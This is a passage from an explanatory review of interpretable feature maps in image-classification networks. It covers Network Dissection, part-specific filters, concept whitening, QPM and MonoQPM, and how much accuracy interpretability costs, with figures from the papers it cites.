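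The experiments show that invisible patterns can be enough for fairly accurate classification, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them when visible features are available and correct. Nakkiran's replication suggests that networks learn both visible features and invisible patterns. With the usual method, his network's predictions matched the true class in 33.2% of cases and, in 27.3%, the class that the wrong labels paired with the visible content.

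People can see texture and often name it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2019) reports that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and that a stronger bias towards shape makes them more accurate and robust. A network that recognises dogs by their fur uses a feature people can name, even if the label "dog" suggests a different one.

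### Named and unnamed features in the same channels

A network's channels probably don't divide cleanly into those that people can name and those that carry everything else. Bau and colleagues found that adversarial attacks on a class can be understood as attacks on the channels most important to it, which for ski resorts include the snow and tree detectors. An invisible pattern could therefore influence the network's answer through a channel whose label is correct for ordinary photographs.

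Oikarinen and Weng found that the photographs that activate a channel most strongly account for very little of its total effect. So even without an attack, a correct label based on those photographs could leave most of the channel's influence unexplained.

Features that people cannot name may matter just as much as those they can. In the comparison by Mahner, Roth and colleagues, the dimensions specific to one model were mostly uninterpretable but mattered just as much for image similarities. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because a dimension can affect those similarities without affecting the class scores.

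The evidence that networks use nameable features is strongest for the late layers of scene classifiers, where removing a bed detector makes the network worse at recognising bedrooms. None of these experiments shows that such features account for most of a network's accuracy, and the results with patterns people can't see are a good reason not to assume that they do.

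## Training networks to have interpretable feature maps

The networks described so far learned nameable features as a by-product of learning to classify. Ordinary design choices affect how many of these features appear. Some methods add interpretability to the training objective or build it into the network's structure.

### Batch normalisation, dropout and width

Bau and colleagues trained variants of AlexNet on Places205 and counted the concept detectors in the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection. Networks trained from different random initial weights had similar numbers of detectors and an accuracy of about 50.0%. Adding batch normalisation raised accuracy to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation also lowers class selectivity.

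Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for training to rotate a layer's axes, because it gives the channels a similar scale. Such a rotation would leave fewer channels matching a concept, as their random rotation did. This is only an intuition, and other design choices can outweigh the effect, since ResNets use batch normalisation and still had the most detectors of the designs compared.

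*Dropout* sets random activations to zero during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Without dropout, AlexNet had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell to 49.2%.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) tested the effect of width by increasing AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and replacing the fully connected layers with global average pooling. The new network had many more channels that matched a concept, and together they matched more distinct concepts, while accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the pooling, because the two changes were made together. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few distinct concepts. Either AlexNet can't separate more concepts than this, or separating more wouldn't help it classify scenes.

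### Filters that each find one part

A channel in a late layer of an ordinary network may respond to both a cat's head and its legs. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) trained each filter to respond to a single part of one kind of object, without using part labels.

Their method compares each feature map with a set of templates. For a map of n × n cells there are n² positive templates, one for each place where the part could be. The template centred on cell μ has the value

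T(i, j) = τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where d is the number of steps from μ to cell (i, j), counting rows plus columns, and τ is a small positive constant. A further, negative template has the value −τ everywhere and represents images that don't contain the part.

When the network processes an image, it finds the strongest cell in the map, multiplies the map by the template centred on that cell and sets negative results to zero. On a 14 × 14 map, the template becomes negative four steps from its centre, so at most 25 of the 196 cells can stay active. A stray response to the cat's legs disappears if it is far enough from the head.

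The mask alone wouldn't train the filter to respond mainly to one part, so Zhang and colleagues also added a term to the training error. This term measures the fit between a map and a template by multiplying them cell by cell and adding up the products. On a 4 × 4 map, leaving out τ, a positive template is 1 at its centre, 0 one step away and −1 everywhere else. A map with a single activation of 6 has a fit of 6 with the template centred there. If the map has a second 6 at least two steps away, its fit with the template centred on either activation is 6 − 6 = 0, so neither template is a clear match.

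The added term is the negative of the *mutual information* between maps and templates, which is how much one can learn from a map about which template it matches. The method assigns each filter to the class that activates it most. Reducing the term pushes the filter's map to show clearly whether the image belongs to that class and, if it does, to have one clear peak.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of four networks and to a new layer after it. They left out residual networks because shortcuts can mix the patterns of several filters in one map. The table shows results for telling one kind of animal from everything else, averaged over six animals. The ordinary network is first in each pair.

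| Network | Part score | Variation in location | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.35 → 0.65 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.36 → 0.71 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.8% → 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.26 → 0.39 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.7% → 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.7% → 95.4% |

The part score is the share of images in which a filter's active region overlaps its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2. The variation in location is the standard deviation of the distance between the map's peak and a landmark such as the head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

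The part score exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers calculated it after the mask had removed stray activations. The location result is better evidence because the mask never moves the strongest cell, so the peaks must have become more consistent through training.

A filter can consistently detect a part that has no name. For example, a filter that always peaked where a horse's neck meets its shoulder would score well on consistency of location. Most of the visualised filters covered animals' heads, but someone still has to look at each filter to find out what it detects.

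### Assigning concepts to channels

Researchers who already know which concepts they want can assign each one to a channel. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced a method for this, *concept whitening*, which replaces one of a network's batch normalisation layers.

Batch normalisation gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any further rescaling, but the channels can still be correlated. Whitening also removes the correlations. Whitened data stays white after any rotation, so the axes can be chosen freely, and concept whitening chooses them using photographs of each concept.

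Concept whitening gives each concept an axis, averages the activation of that concept's photographs on it, and looks for the rotation with the highest total across concepts. For example, if the dog and car channels d and c are already white, the earlier mixtures d + c and d − c are also white once divided by √2. Suppose the first mixed axis is meant for dogs and the second for cars. A dog with d = 1 and c = 0 gives 0.71 on the first, and a car with d = 0 and c = 1 gives −0.71 on the second, for a total of 0. With d and c themselves as the axes, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Concept whitening updates the rotation once every 20 batches and otherwise trains the network to classify as usual.

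Chen and colleagues used photographs of concepts such as "airplane", "bed" and "person" from a dataset other than the one the network was learning to classify. In a late layer of a ResNet-18, the photographs with the highest activation on each axis showed the concept assigned to that axis. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. So even when researchers choose a channel's label before training, they still have to check what the channel detects.

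They also measured how much a concept matters to a class by shuffling the values on the concept's axis among photographs and recording how much the error grew. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the network much worse at recognising airfields but hardly affected how well it recognised bedrooms.

### Information outside the named channels

A network could have a perfect "airplane" channel and still carry information about airplanes in other channels. Explanations based only on the airplane channel would then miss part of what the network uses.

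Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with an extra loss for predicting seven concepts from seven chosen channels. They then measured how similar the whole layer's activations were for photographs of different concepts, on a scale where 1 means as similar as for photographs of the same concept.

| Network | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 |
| With the extra loss | 0.85 |
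| With concept whitening | 0.35 |

The extra loss barely separated the concepts in the layer as a whole. This is only indirect evidence about hidden information, because similarity doesn't show which channels a later layer could use to find aeroplanes.

Concept whitening does much better, but it can't rule out hidden information either, because uncorrelated channels can still share information. Suppose one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another always equals the square of the first. Their correlation is zero, but you can tell from the second whether the first is zero. One could test for hidden information directly by deleting the "airplane" axis and training a classifier to detect aeroplanes from the remaining axes.

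Removing all correlation between channels may also be too strict. Aeroplanes and sky usually appear together, so a layer that keeps them uncorrelated has to represent at least one of them unnaturally. Chen and colleagues suggest giving related concepts a group of channels that are allowed to correlate with one another.

The filters trained by Zhang and colleagues may also encode hidden information. The training loss controls the shape of a map but not which pixels cause the peak. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the receptive field covers most of the photograph, so the height of a peak on a dog's head could depend partly on the grass behind the dog.

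### Five features for each class

Another approach is to limit how many channels contribute to each class score. The *Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model* (QPM; Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) typically keeps 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels and assigns five to each class. A class's score is the unweighted sum of its five channels' averages over their feature maps.

To build the model, the researchers first train an ordinary network with a loss that encourages features to respond in different parts of the image. They then choose the 50 features and assign them to classes by solving an optimisation problem. Finally, they train the network again with these assignments fixed. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which extends the method to visual foundation models, explains that the features adapt to their assignments in this last step and become more interpretable.

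The optimisation favours features that correlate with their assigned classes and penalises choosing similar features. For example, if two features correlate strongly with the same ten birds, it may be better to choose one of them and a third feature that correlates less strongly with ten other birds. Each class must also have a different set of five features. This is easy to achieve because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50.

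This makes classes easy to compare. In one model, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The model should therefore confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph in which it does.

Limiting each class score to a few features doesn't give each feature a single meaning. If a network has 50 features for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses five for each class, each feature is used for 100 classes on average. It would be surprising if all 100 shared one important property.

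### Splitting the features that stay mixed

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, tested whether features had mixed meanings by training QPMs on a combined set of 200 kinds of bird and 196 models of car. Many features were used for both birds and cars, which have little in common except colour. The final layer can't hold features in superposition, because each class score is the sum of five separate features, but a single feature can still respond to several different things.

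*MonoQPM* splits such features without retraining the network. For each feature, it takes correctly classified training photographs from the classes that use that feature. It measures how much of each earlier feature map is active and reduces these measurements to one number per photograph. If the numbers form separate clusters, it treats each cluster as a concept and assigns the classes to the concepts their photographs fall into. It chooses the number of clusters using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones.

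In three convolutional designs, the method separated birds from cars in every feature, although it received only the class labels and no information about which classes were birds and which were cars.

To check whether the split is useful, the researchers had the models give a set of possible classes for each photograph, with the sets just large enough to include the correct class at a fixed rate. A feature with two triggers, such as birds and cars, makes these sets larger, because a photograph of a bird also raises the scores of car classes that share the feature. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were only 66% as large as the original QPM's when both had to include the correct class 88% of the time.

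The next table uses *fuzziness*, which summarises how plausible the wrong classes look at all such rates (lower is better). The simple split groups classes with similar weights in the original network, dividing each feature into two on average.

| Dataset | Concepts per feature | Ordinary ResNet-50 | QPM | Simple split | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.58 | 2.05 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
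| Cars | 2.38 | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Birds and cars | 2.64 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 |

Splitting the features clearly helps, so the original features were probably mixed. It is less clear whether MonoQPM finds the correct concepts, because the simple split does about as well. The gains also depend on how the sets are built, and with a second method the ImageNet figure fell only from 9.73 to 9.33. MonoQPM is designed to predict the same most likely class as the QPM, so the split can't correct the model's top prediction.

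The clusters may also make a feature look more mixed than it is. They reflect activity throughout the earlier layers, not only the activity that drives the feature, so gulls and sparrows would probably form separate clusters even if the feature detected the eyes of both. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a similar case, where they can't tell from the photographs whether a feature responds to birds' eyes in general or to something different in each group.

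### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Papers on these methods often say that interpretability costs little or no accuracy. The results are mixed.

| Method | Task | Ordinary network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part filters (VGG-16) | One animal against everything else | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Part filters (VGG-16) | Choosing among six animals | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Concept whitening (ResNet-18) | 365 kinds of scene | 54.5% | 53.9% |
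| Concept whitening (ResNet-50) | 365 kinds of scene | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| QPM (ResNet-50) | 200 kinds of bird | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| QPM (ResNet-50) | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.1% | 74.2% |

In the first row, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part filters did better with six animals because filters with clear meanings made the rest of the training easier. The extra convolutional layer in their modified networks may also have helped. Their largest test had 30 classes, so it is unclear whether tying each filter to one class would work with 1,000 classes, many of which share parts. Leavitt and Morcos found that encouraging class selectivity lowered accuracy.

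Concept whitening comes closest to making feature maps interpretable without reducing accuracy, probably because it restricts the network least. These runs assigned only three concepts to a layer with many more channels. Whitening and rotation are also reversible, so they lose no information by themselves.

QPM restricts the network far more, using 50 features instead of 2,048. Its accuracy on ImageNet drops by 1.9 points, which is modest for that reduction but still means about 950 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation photographs.

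Comparing a method only with similar ones can hide a much larger loss of accuracy. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, train each layer on its own objective instead of passing error signals back through the whole network. They say their results confirm that interpretability doesn't compromise performance, but this holds only in comparison with other methods that train layers separately. Their network reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.9% for ordinary training, and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.9%. They measured interpretability on different networks, which they had trained on CLIP's representations of images, so the accuracy and interpretability figures don't describe the same model.
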